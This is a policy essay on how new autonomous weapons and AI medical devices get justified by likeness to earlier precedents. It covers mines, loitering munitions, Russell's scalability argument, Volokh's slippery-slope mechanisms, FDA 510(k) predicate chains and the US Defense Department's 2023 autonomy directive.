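The first hypothetical case is a mine built exactly like CAPTOR, except that it also attacks surface ships. It sits in the same deep water, stays where the crew left it and waits no longer than CAPTOR did. CAPTOR was unlikely to meet civilians because it ignored surface ships, and hardly any civilians travel in submarines. The new mine could attack the merchant ships that cross the same water every day. If ten pass each day and the mine mistakes one in a thousand for a warship (both figures are again invented), it has about a 45 per cent chance of attacking a merchant ship over 60 days. Changing one variable, the target profile, has therefore defeated a reason that depended on another, the absence of civilians.

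The navy could try to restore that reason by announcing the minefield so that ships keep out. Such warnings have a mixed record. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs around landmines proved ineffective at protecting civilians. A warning at sea might work better because ships have charts and radios, but a navy that relied on one would have to show that crews received and obeyed it.

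The second case is a drone like the Harpy that looks for vehicles with a camera instead of listening for radars. A defender might cite the Tomahawk cruise missile, which had a camera in the 1980s. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, mentions this precedent. The Tomahawk compared pictures of the ground below with stored images to find its position on the way to a target that people had chosen. The drone uses its camera to choose the target, which is the step that worries people.

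Ukraine believes it has already faced something close to this second case. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that traced the deaths to an autonomous targeting system. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same report, the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage think Russia lets the software pick the final target.

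The evidence comes from one side in a war, though it rests on physical wreckage. Even if the investigators are right, the deaths do not show that the software misidentified its target, since it may have been looking for a petrol station. A drone that identified its targets perfectly would be just as dangerous to the people there. The Harpy's users could count on its targets being military, and often on their being separate from homes and shops, but neither can be assumed of a petrol station. The comparison might still hold on a closed desert battlefield with only military vehicles.

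A homing torpedo with a better, learned classifier is the easiest of the four. The aircrew still picks the submarine, and Fido's short run and depth ceiling still apply. If the classifier can only reject noises that the old circuit would have homed on, the new torpedo will rarely hit anything that the old one would have spared, though it might occasionally reject one noise and go on to find another. The software may be entirely new and hard to explain, but no reason for accepting Fido depended on the details of its circuit.

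A navy could undermine this case by relying too much on the classifier. If commanders lifted the ban on dropping homing torpedoes near Allied ships because the new software can tell a destroyer from a submarine, the safety of the destroyer's crew would depend on the software, and the old record would be no evidence of how well it works. The same would be true if crews began dropping the torpedo into empty ocean and letting it search for targets on its own.

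The last case is cheap munitions that an army releases by the thousand to hunt people. Nearly every variable in the table has changed, and no crew can watch thousands of attacks. The low price also weakens a protection for bystanders. Jacques's calculations concern wasted weapons, since a munition that attacks a lookalike can't attack its real target. When a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target, its chance of success begins to fall steeply once it would make more than about one false attack per 100 square kilometres. If the munition is expensive, this gives the army a selfish reason to restrict the search, which also protects bystanders.

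When munitions are cheap, the army can send ten instead. That raises both the chance of finding the target and the number of wrong attacks. With the invented figures above, ten munitions that each searched 62 square miles would make between four and five wrong attacks on average. Some might hit the same object, because munitions with the same software tend to make the same errors. Jacques gives an example in which the average chance of misreading a lookalike is 10 per cent, but some kinds of lookalike are more deceptive. If one munition has misread an object, the chance that the next one will do so rises to 14.5 per cent.

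### Numbers and mass killing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known argument that numbers alone can create a threshold. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) calls a weapon scalable if its users can increase its effect just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill many people, but only with a million soldiers to carry them, and an army that size needs something like a state behind it. A few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. In Russell's view, this makes them weapons of mass destruction and shifts power toward terrorists and criminal groups. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues in *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* that an army with autonomous weapons can double the harm it does without doubling its soldiers, which an army with guns cannot do.

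The argument doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes, which is an unusual strength. If the person giving the orders wants to kill civilians, a weapon that always hits the intended victim is worse than an unreliable one, so evidence of accuracy doesn't answer the argument. The precedents don't answer it either, because the need for crews limited the harm they could do. Someone had to fly each Fido to its submarine, and a Phalanx is mounted on a crewed ship.

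The argument proves less than some campaigners want. It gives little reason to object to guns that shoot down missiles, since nobody could massacre a town with them. It applies most strongly to small, cheap weapons that can find people. Russell's claim that a million weapons need only a few people also seems too strong, since somebody has to transport, charge, arm and launch them, and the other side will try to jam or shoot them down. Still, the important number is weapons per person, which can rise a long way before it reaches Russell's extreme. If a crew of three could launch 300 drones that each killed independently, the old limit would already have loosened a great deal.

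By the autumn of 2026 this had not happened, but it was no longer a remote prospect. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reported that Russia and Ukraine were both using AI in combat to recognise targets and steer toward them, and thought it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones would be on the battlefield within a few years. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, warned that people could turn ordinary camera drones into autonomous weapons with open-source software, and that once such software existed, it would inevitably spread around the world. The Zaporizhzhia drone gives this some support. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, it ran on a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can find through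 resellers. Export rules that work for fighter jets are much harder to enforce for a part that small and common.

### When the new system is safer than the old one

Defenders can reply that some differences of degree are improvements, such as a seeker that misreads fewer lookalikes, and that a critic who treats every change as a threshold would have kept armies using the cruder weapon. In the invented example, cutting the misreading rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would reduce the chance of a wrong attack from 46 per cent to about 6 per cent. The roboticist Ron Arkin has similarly argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

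Weapons can also check each other. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions in which neither could attack until the second confirmed the first's report. Where false matches were frequent, confirmation raised the pair's chance of destroying its target from about 14 to 38 per cent, because fewer munitions were wasted on lookalikes. Where false matches were rare and the warheads powerful, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 per cent, because the pair sometimes rejected a real target. An army that cares only about destroying targets would therefore drop confirmation in the second case, even though bystanders would still benefit from it. Jacques assumed that the two munitions make independent errors, which is optimistic for weapons with the same software.

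Russell replies that Arkin's comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers assumes armies would use the weapons in the same places, against the same people and as often as they now use soldiers. He likens this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they used to throw spears. He adds that Arkin's side cannot claim both that trained soldiers follow the laws of war too poorly to be trusted and that dictators and terrorists would follow them well enough not to misuse autonomous weapons.

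On the first point, Russell and Arkin can both be right about different weapons. If a torpedo with a better classifier replaces an old one in the same attacks, its lower error rate means fewer mistakes. But if an army starts searching new places because its seeker is better, the gain can disappear. Halving the misreading rate from 2 to 1 per cent while quadrupling the area from 62 to 248 square miles gives 1.24 expected false matches, twice as many as before. Anyone who defends a weapon on the grounds of better recognition therefore has to promise, preferably in writing, that it will be used only under the old conditions.

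Experts also disagree about whether better technology can reduce the need for human control. At a 2019 workshop, Boulanin and colleagues found that some experts thought more sophisticated weapons could take over more of the job and would need less control during an attack. Others thought that the laws of war require people to make certain judgements, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, however good the machine becomes. Both groups agreed that, for now, commanders should control at least how the weapon operates, where they use it, and how people supervise it.

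### How to test a claimed threshold

A critic who claims that a weapon has crossed a threshold should be able to name the variable that changed and say which reason for accepting earlier weapons no longer holds as a result. The objection then becomes a testable prediction rather than a complaint about novelty. If the critic claims that a camera drone will attack civilian vehicles far more often than a Harpy attacks civilian objects, engineers can check this without killing anyone by flying the seeker on an aircraft with no warhead and recording what it would have attacked.

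Jacques describes putting the results in a table called a confusion matrix. Each column is a kind of object that was present, such as a missile launcher, a bus or a tractor, and each row is what the software declared it to be. Each cell holds the share of encounters with that object that led to that declaration, so each column adds up to one. Combined with a count of buses and tractors in the place where the army wants to fight, the table gives the expected number of false matches there. A test over an empty range can fill in the table, but it can't provide that count. Testers also need many encounters because, as with firing records, only a long run without mistakes can show that errors are rare.

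Seekers also have a setting for how closely an object must match the profile. A looser setting finds more real targets and more false ones. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, studied how to choose this setting for a search munition while capping the chance of a false attack. Setting the cap first is useful in the policy argument too, because if both sides agree on it before the tests, neither can change it after seeing the results.

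A second test is to return the disputed variable to an accepted level and see whether the objection remains. If a critic says that a loitering munition searches too large an area, one can ask whether the critic would accept it if it searched half a square mile. If so, the objection is about area, and the two sides can negotiate a limit. If not, the critic objects to something else, such as the absence of a supervisor. A similar test applies to defenders who insist that the difference is only one of degree. If they accept 62 square miles, they should be able to say whether 6,000 would be too many, and why.

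Flight tests cannot settle claims about numbers and spread, but analysts can find out how many people it takes to launch a hundred of the weapons, what each one costs, and whether a buyer can get the parts without a government's permission. The claim that a weapon lets small groups kill on a mass scale would be much weaker if every launch needed a trained crew and a truck.

A few claimed thresholds don't depend on quantities. Some people hold that a machine should never select a human being to kill, because that reduces a person to a set of data points. They would object even if the machine made no errors. One can still ask whether they apply the principle consistently. Boulanin and colleagues observe that anti-personnel mines share this feature, so anyone who holds this view should reject those mines too, including mines laid where only soldiers will walk.

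## Chains of small steps from one precedent to the next

Testing one claimed difference at a time works well when comparing only two systems. But a new weapon or device often follows a long chain of precedents, and its makers usually justify it by its likeness to the most recent one. Every comparison in the chain can be accurate, and the last system can still be one that nobody would have accepted if its makers had proposed it at the start.

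### Why likeness does not carry along a chain

One case can be like a second, and the second like a third, without the first being like the third, because likeness tolerates small differences and these add up. Suppose a reviewer counts two drones as alike if one hunts for at most 50 per cent longer than the other, and the army already has approval for a drone that hunts for 10 minutes. A 15-minute drone is like the approved one, and a 22-minute drone is like the 15-minute one. But the 22-minute drone hunts for more than twice as long as the approved one, so those two don't count as alike.

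Repeated increases also compound. Ten steps that each add 50 per cent to a risk multiply it by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the first system made one fatal mistake in 10,000 uses, the system ten steps later would make one in about 173 uses. Smaller steps only delay the result, since increases of 10 per cent multiply a risk by 2.6 after ten steps and by 117 after fifty. The area that a weapon searches can grow in the same way. Nineteen increases of 50 per cent would take it from the patch that one Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers to almost 60 square miles, roughly what LOCAAS could search.

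A chain can also go wrong even if no feature increases from step to step, because each step may rely on a different similarity. Accepting a ship's gun that shoots down missiles might justify putting the same gun on an army base, since the machine is identical. The base might then let its gun fire at trucks that rush the gate, since the place and crew are the same. That might justify a robot that patrols nearby roads and fires at trucks, since the targets are the same. But people tolerated the ship's gun because it fired at incoming missiles and stayed beside the crew it protected, and neither is true of the robot.

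Small doubts about each step also add up. If a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that each comparison in a chain of ten is sound, and any errors are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 35 per cent.

### How one step makes the next likelier

This arithmetic describes what happens if people keep taking steps, but a critic still has to explain why they would. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh identified several ways one decision can make another more likely, even when most people would have rejected the second decision at the outset.

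One step can lead to the next by making it easier. Volokh's example is the claim that gun registration might lead to gun confiscation. Confiscation is difficult while the government doesn't know who owns guns, and a register removes much of that difficulty. Some voters who opposed confiscation only because it was hard to carry out may then support it without changing their values. Something similar could happen with the Altius drones, which can already fly a whole mission unaided, although an operator makes the final decision. An army that owns them could remove the operator by changing its orders, without buying anything.

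The first step can also change what people think is right. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured banning guns altogether and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly as a way to "desensitize the public". People often take a rule's existence as evidence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Volokh adds that this depends on what people believe those reasons are. If people remember Phalanx as proof that machines may choose targets, and forget that it protects a ship from missiles, they will more readily accept weapons that have little else in common with it. Judges may also defer to the policy behind an earlier ruling even when it doesn't bind them because, according to Volokh, they tend to be reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgement.

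Volokh's third mechanism is that people put up with small changes. Voters and officials have little time, so they save their opposition for large proposals. The tenth small step may therefore meet no more resistance than the first, although the total change is now large.

The philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "Which Slopes Are Slippery?" separates reasonable distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, from effective ones, which people can hold to. A rule that drones may attack vehicles only when there is "little risk" to civilians is reasonable, but commanders under pressure could gradually stretch it. A 30-minute limit on flight time is more arbitrary but may last longer because everyone can see when somebody breaks it. A defender who points to a sensible place to stop therefore hasn't shown that people would stop there, but the critic must still give grounds for thinking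 they would not.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how such steps can follow one another inside a careful organisation. The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that the joint would still seal, and continued flying. Later flights brought more damage, which the engineers compared with the damage they had already accepted. Challenger then launched with its joints far colder than on any earlier flight, and one failed.

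Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed them to treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. When gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because a ring failed only if it eroded all the way through. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The shrinking role of operators in air defence may be another example, if Bode and Watts are right that militaries came to see it as normal.

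### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American medical devices offer unusually well-documented chains because the law requires manufacturers to name the precedent. Before 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review devices before they went on sale. That year, Congress divided devices into three classes by risk and intended the riskiest to need full approval, with evidence that they were safe and effective. For most devices in the middle class, a manufacturer can instead use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. It notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, known as the predicate.

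Substantial equivalence means that a new device has the same intended use and the same technology as the predicate, the older device it is compared with. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about safety. In 1990 Congress confirmed that the predicate could be a device that had reached the market after 1976, which let chains form. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received 4,151 submissions claiming substantial equivalence.

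The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, to review the process. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's report, concluded that the 510(k) route does not generally evaluate whether a device is safe and effective, and could not do so while equivalence remained the standard. A successful comparison shows only that the new device is as safe as the old one. The FDA had sorted the pre-1976 devices into classes by type, and nobody had assessed them individually, so many chains started from a device simply because doctors were already using it. The institute's committee recommended replacing the route. The device industry's main lobbying group rejected this, and its president objected, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World, that the committee wanted to stop trying to fix serious problems in how the FDA ran the route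 and to replace it with an "untried, unproven and unspecified" legal structure.

In 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant that shows what worried the committee. DePuy matched the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball to different predicates. Each match was fair, but no earlier device had combined all three features, as RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains.

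In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat operations much more often than other hip patients. The three hips still counted as predicates, because a device loses that status only if the FDA takes it off the market or a court rules against it, and neither had happened.

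Nobody had tested the ASR XL hip implant in a clinical trial before it went on sale. Australia's national register of joint replacements showed an unusually high rate of repeat surgery within nine months, which then became much worse. DePuy began a recall on 23 August 2010, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011). Kim reported for the University of California that the rate of further surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. Some patients also had chromium from the joint in their blood.

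Compounding explains only part of this failure. The ASR XL differed from its ancestors, but they were already bad, so a reviewer who compared it directly with the McKee-Farrar might have found the two about equally safe. The Australian register exposed the problem because it compared the ASR XL with the other hips surgeons were using at the time.

Other chains have changed the device itself much more. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including those for surgical sponges and operating tables. A robot is not equivalent to a sponge, but the comparisons worked because each covered one component or one modest change, and the robot put the components together. They call this gradual change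 predicate creep and note that laboratory testing handles small amounts of it well in most cases.

### Chains that lead to AI

Medical software that uses AI has mostly entered the American market by the same route. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a first-generation predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next.

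Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced this change in task across 98 programs that help doctors read medical images. One family descends from OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones. The FDA accepted it as the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara then became the usual predicate for later breast cancer programs and for one that looks for prostate cancer. In another family, a program that detects heart disease on ultrasound used a breast ultrasound program as its predicate, with the type of scan as the link.

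The FDA's broad definitions allow such links. A reviewer could regard a fracture program and a breast program as the same thing, software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to check, and so the clearance carried over. But success at finding fractures is almost no evidence that a different program can find tumours, because the two learned from different images and make different mistakes.

Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatches among the other 73 programs, most of which alert doctors to urgent scans. That result depends on how broadly one describes a program's job. All 67 alerting programs descend from Viz.AI, which checks for blocked arteries in the brain, but only 31 of them analyze brain scans. If programs were compared by organ, many of the alerting programs would also be mismatches.

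Newer chains are growing quickly. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would add ten links in about 22 years. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 contained no AI, and 137 had entered the market through the 510(k) route themselves.

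### The case for small steps

Defenders of stepwise approval can argue that engineers have made most things safer this way. A small change leaves most of the old evidence relevant, and a manufacturer can see how one version performs before building the next. Starting each review from nothing would be slow. Almarie and colleagues found a median review of 151 days for the 510(k) route, against 372 days for the route for new kinds of device with no predicate. Some patients would go without a better device during those extra months.

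Most chains also seem to do little harm. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled about 11 per cent of the 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared by comparison from 2008 to 2023, some for faults as minor as a hole in the packaging. The Institute of Medicine's committee, though critical, did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and it accepted that long use in clinics gives some confidence in a device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reported that devices that went through full approval had 2.7 times the rate of recall. Dhawan and colleagues attribute this to the greater danger of the devices that need full approval, so the figure does not show that comparison is the safer route.

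This defence's weak point is its assumption that people will notice when a step goes wrong. The committee found that information about devices already on sale was too poor to be a useful guide to their safety. Gradual decline is especially easy to miss. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI after approval, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture an AI program that slowly gets worse, because nobody has to report slow decline.

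Small steps are hard to detect statistically, even with good records. Suppose one version of a device fails once in 1,000 uses and the next fails 1.5 times in 1,000. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, investigators would need about 78,000 uses of each version. After ten such 50 per cent increases, the failure rate would be almost 6 per cent, and about 140 uses each of the first and latest versions would be enough to detect the change. When a new version of an implant arrives after two years, investigators have also had little chance to learn how the old one, meant to last 15 years, will wear.

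A device is also more likely to fail seriously if its predicate did. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as similar devices with other predicates. The FDA reserves Class I recalls for a likely risk of serious injury or death. According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had used the route. That comparison makes the route look safer than it is, because it sets five years of recalls against a number of submissions that would take almost 30 years at the present rate. A regulatory expert quoted by RAPS (2023) gave a better reply, that a recall may follow from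 a later change to the predicate, in which case a device that copied the earlier version may not share the fault.

### Keeping a chain within limits

One safeguard is to compare each new system with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. Reviewers would then see the accumulated change, and small samples might be enough to measure it. The hip implant shows that the original must have been properly evaluated. If it wasn't, the new system should be compared with the best one in current use.

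This matters for weapons because the United States requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon only if it differs substantially from the approved one. If reviewers compare each version with the previous one, even when that one had no senior review, a weapon could change completely without senior officials seeing it again. Comparing each version with the last one senior officials examined avoids this, because the changes will eventually add up to a substantial difference. AI developers who compare each new model with their previous one face the same problem.

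Another safeguard is a cumulative limit, which caps the total change however many steps it takes. Since 2025 the FDA has had a detailed version for AI devices, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make to the software and what tests each must pass, and any other change needs a new review. Only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied in 2024, when the idea was new, had such a plan. A similar limit for a search weapon could be a fixed ceiling on the expected number of wrong attacks per mission. An army could improve the seeker or extend the flight as often as it liked, provided the expected number stayed below the ceiling.

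Regulators can also let precedents lapse. The FDA considered a version of this in 2018, when it proposed publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but it dropped the focus on age after public comments. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an old implant may have years of evidence behind it, while newer software may have better protection against hackers. Research reported by MedTech Dive also supports dropping the focus on age. Manufacturers were less likely to recall new devices that relied on older predicates, and much more likely to recall those whose predicates had three or more recalls under way.

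Evidence of harm is therefore a better reason than age for retiring a precedent. The 2023 draft advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the draft as unfinished, and it would only be advice even once final. Ardaugh and colleagues also wanted a public register of withdrawn devices with the reason for each withdrawal, since otherwise a device that sold badly looks the same as one that injured people.

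Firm limits can also help defenders of new systems. Volokh argues that people who would welcome a modest step may oppose it because they fear what comes next, and that a constitutional barrier to later steps can remove that fear. Gun owners who were sure the courts would block confiscation would have less reason to oppose a gun register. Similarly, some critics who now oppose every new loitering munition might accept one that searches 5 square miles if they trusted that the next version would not search 50.

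## Rules and definitions that cover old and new systems

A cap on search area or on mistaken attacks is useful only if people agree which weapons it applies to. Much of the dispute over old and new systems is therefore about definitions, and a few words in a definition can settle it before anyone has examined a particular weapon.

In their November 2026 paper, Lundgren and Wood sort the existing definitions of autonomous weapons into two families. The "standard" view, which the Pentagon shares with many of its critics, requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. The "demanding" view adds requirements, such as the weapon's ability to understand its commander's purpose or alter its own programming.

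### Broad definitions

On the standard view, Phalanx in automatic mode, the Harpy and the landmine are all autonomous weapons. Defenders of new weapons can therefore reply to a proposed ban on autonomous weapons that it would remove warships' protection against missiles. They can also answer the charge that autonomous weapons are a dangerous novelty by pointing out that navies have had them since about 1980. Both replies use the term correctly, but neither is evidence about a drone that hunts people in a town.

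Campaigners can define autonomous weapons broadly without seeking to ban them all. They might ask for legal review and testing of every autonomous weapon, which Phalanx can pass, and a ban only on a smaller group, such as weapons that attack people.

Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is broader than its users realise. It doesn't require a machine, so it could cover the dogs that armies train to attack, or the bats that American researchers hoped to load with incendiary devices and release over Japan in the Second World War. It could also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda, if picking them out counts as selecting a target and messaging them counts as engaging it. The chatbot is a more practical worry than the bats, because a category that contains both a chatbot and a drone armed with missiles is of little help to a regulator.

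### Narrow definitions

British military doctrine, by contrast, reserved the word "autonomous" from 2011 for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction, and the 2017 edition kept that wording. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge shows this kind of understanding if he blows it up because the enemy is about to capture it. No weapon of the time had such understanding, so the Ministry of Defence could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

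The British definitions classed Phalanx as automated, not autonomous, along with any drone that matched vehicles to a target profile and dived on them. A ban on autonomous weapons, defined this way, would have prohibited nothing that anyone could build. Lundgren and Wood conclude that the wording seemed designed to let the government reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The ministry softened the wording in 2022, and its denial now concerns armed autonomous aircraft.

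General-purpose AI models can follow loosely worded instructions and often work out what the user wanted. A drone that ran on one might therefore count as autonomous under the 2011 definition, while Phalanx still would not. The definition, which once covered no systems, could now cover only the newest ones.

China's 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks gave an even narrower definition. It covered only weapons that are lethal, work without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and teach themselves new abilities beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government can support banning it and still build almost any other.

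A narrow definition can also favour critics. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard defined an autonomous weapon as, among other things, an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to pass the legal review that international law requires. If so, anyone who accepts the definition has more or less accepted a ban. The objection seems too strong for weapons that change only their internal states, since even a simple homing circuit does that as it steers, but it is fair for weapons that rewrite their own rules in the field.

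### A definition built from parts

Lundgren and Wood propose a short base definition that people can add to as a particular discussion requires. It defines autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets once activated, without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes animals used as weapons, such as dogs and bats. "If working properly" keeps a weapon covered by a rule even when it is temporarily broken.

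The additions describe how autonomous the weapon is and in which functions, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it attacks people or objects. They also describe whether it can move, whether it works in a swarm, and whether it uses explosives, radio jamming, computer attacks or propaganda. A treaty could then ban mobile weapons that attack people without covering Phalanx, so a defender who cited Phalanx against the treaty would be citing a weapon it doesn't ban.

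This discourages the habit of defending or condemning the whole class at once. But most of the additions describe the machine, while several of the reasons for accepting earlier weapons concerned where and for how long people used them. None of the paper's ten headings covers how large an area the weapon searches or how long it stays active, and nearby civilians come up only in the discussion of explosives. CAPTOR's description under these headings would be much the same whether it was used in an empty ocean or a shipping lane. Lundgren and Wood acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and their scheme could include a limit on area or duration.

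Building a definition from parts is also political, because each government can propose a part that excludes its own weapons. The paper recommends that everyone be open about their aims, which may be difficult for diplomats.

### What the US directive exempts

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons combines a broad definition with a list of weapons that need no special approval. It prohibits no type of weapon, but it has caused confusion since 2012. As Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch described the first edition as a moratorium, and some Pentagon leaders also treated it as a barrier to building autonomous weapons. The directive's main tool is an extra approval called the senior review, in which three of the department's top officials examine a weapon before formal development and again before it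 enters service.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, but it does apply to guided munitions that can select their own targets. CAPTOR was both a mine and the container for such a munition, and the directive has no definition of a mine that would settle whether it is covered. CAPTOR would probably be excluded just because it is called a mine, as would the altered version that also attacks merchant ships. The exclusion is reasonable because mines have their own treaties and rules, but it means that nobody can cite the directive as official approval of the way mines choose targets.

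Other weapons covered by the directive are exempt from the senior review. The most important group is supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle. These weapons may fire only at materiel (military equipment). The conditions closely resemble those that Scharre and Horowitz found in the automatic defences of the 1980s, so the exemption in effect puts into writing the reasons people accepted Phalanx.

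The exemption still covers shooting down a crewed jet, because the jet counts as equipment. It also has no conditions about civilians, so a supervised gun near a busy airport could qualify as easily as one in the middle of the ocean. The ordinary testing and legal review would have to address the risk to airliners.

The exemption has also grown. In 2012 it covered the defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 edition added networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Each addition is a modest step from Phalanx. Together they extend the exemption to a weapon with no crew beside it and no human lives to protect, although an operator must still be able to stop it.

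Weapons with two modes are harder to classify. The directive requires the senior review for any weapon that has both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies. A sentry gun that can fire at people unaided would therefore need the review, even if every customer used the password mode. Whether a drone like the Altius needs it depends on whether the Pentagon intends the drone to work as an autonomous weapon, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use.

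The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also imprecise. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The mission began as semi-autonomous because the commander selected a specific group of targets. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, they are doing something close to what LOCAAS would have done, and the directive does not make clear when the commander's original selection stops applying.

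### When approval of an old weapon stops covering a new one

The directive also sets a test for when an earlier approval no longer serves as a precedent. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets, or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside what the officials approved.

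On a strict reading, a modified weapon is compared with the version that senior officials examined, not with its latest modification. This guards against a series of small changes adding up to a large one without a new review. However, the directive does not define "substantially", which weakens the safeguard. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the armed service or agency concerned asks, and that body usually wants the weapon.

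If a service modifies a weapon that never went through the senior review and the result is autonomous, the new version needs the review unless an exemption covers it. Kahn stresses that this holds even if the military has used the original for years. A company that adds automatic target selection to a familiar missile therefore can't rely on the missile's record. This rule is probably the directive's clearest rejection of a continuity argument.

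The table applies the 2023 rules to weapons discussed so far, supposing in each case that the US military wanted to use them.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR, or a version that also attacks surface ships | Probably not | The directive does not apply to mines |
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | No | It is supervised, defends a crew and fires at objects |
| Sentry gun with a mode that fires at people unaided | Yes | People are not materiel |
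| Harpy | Yes | Nobody supervises it, and it attacks radars instead of defending a position |
| Approved Harpy, later given a camera to hunt vehicles | Yes, a new one | Its targets and algorithms have changed substantially |
| Homing torpedo with a learned classifier | No, if the aircrew still selects the submarine | It remains semi-autonomous |
| Approved loitering munition, later launched by the thousand | Unclear | Numbers are not among the five respects |

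The last row is the most troubling because Russell's argument about mass killing depends on how many weapons a few people can launch, and the army could multiply that number without changing the algorithms, targets or environment. Officials might treat a mass launch as a new mission, but they are not required to.

The directive bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption unless they get specific approval. They would need that approval, for example, to take the Phalanx gun off its ship and use it to hunt trucks. The deputy secretary of defense can, however, waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

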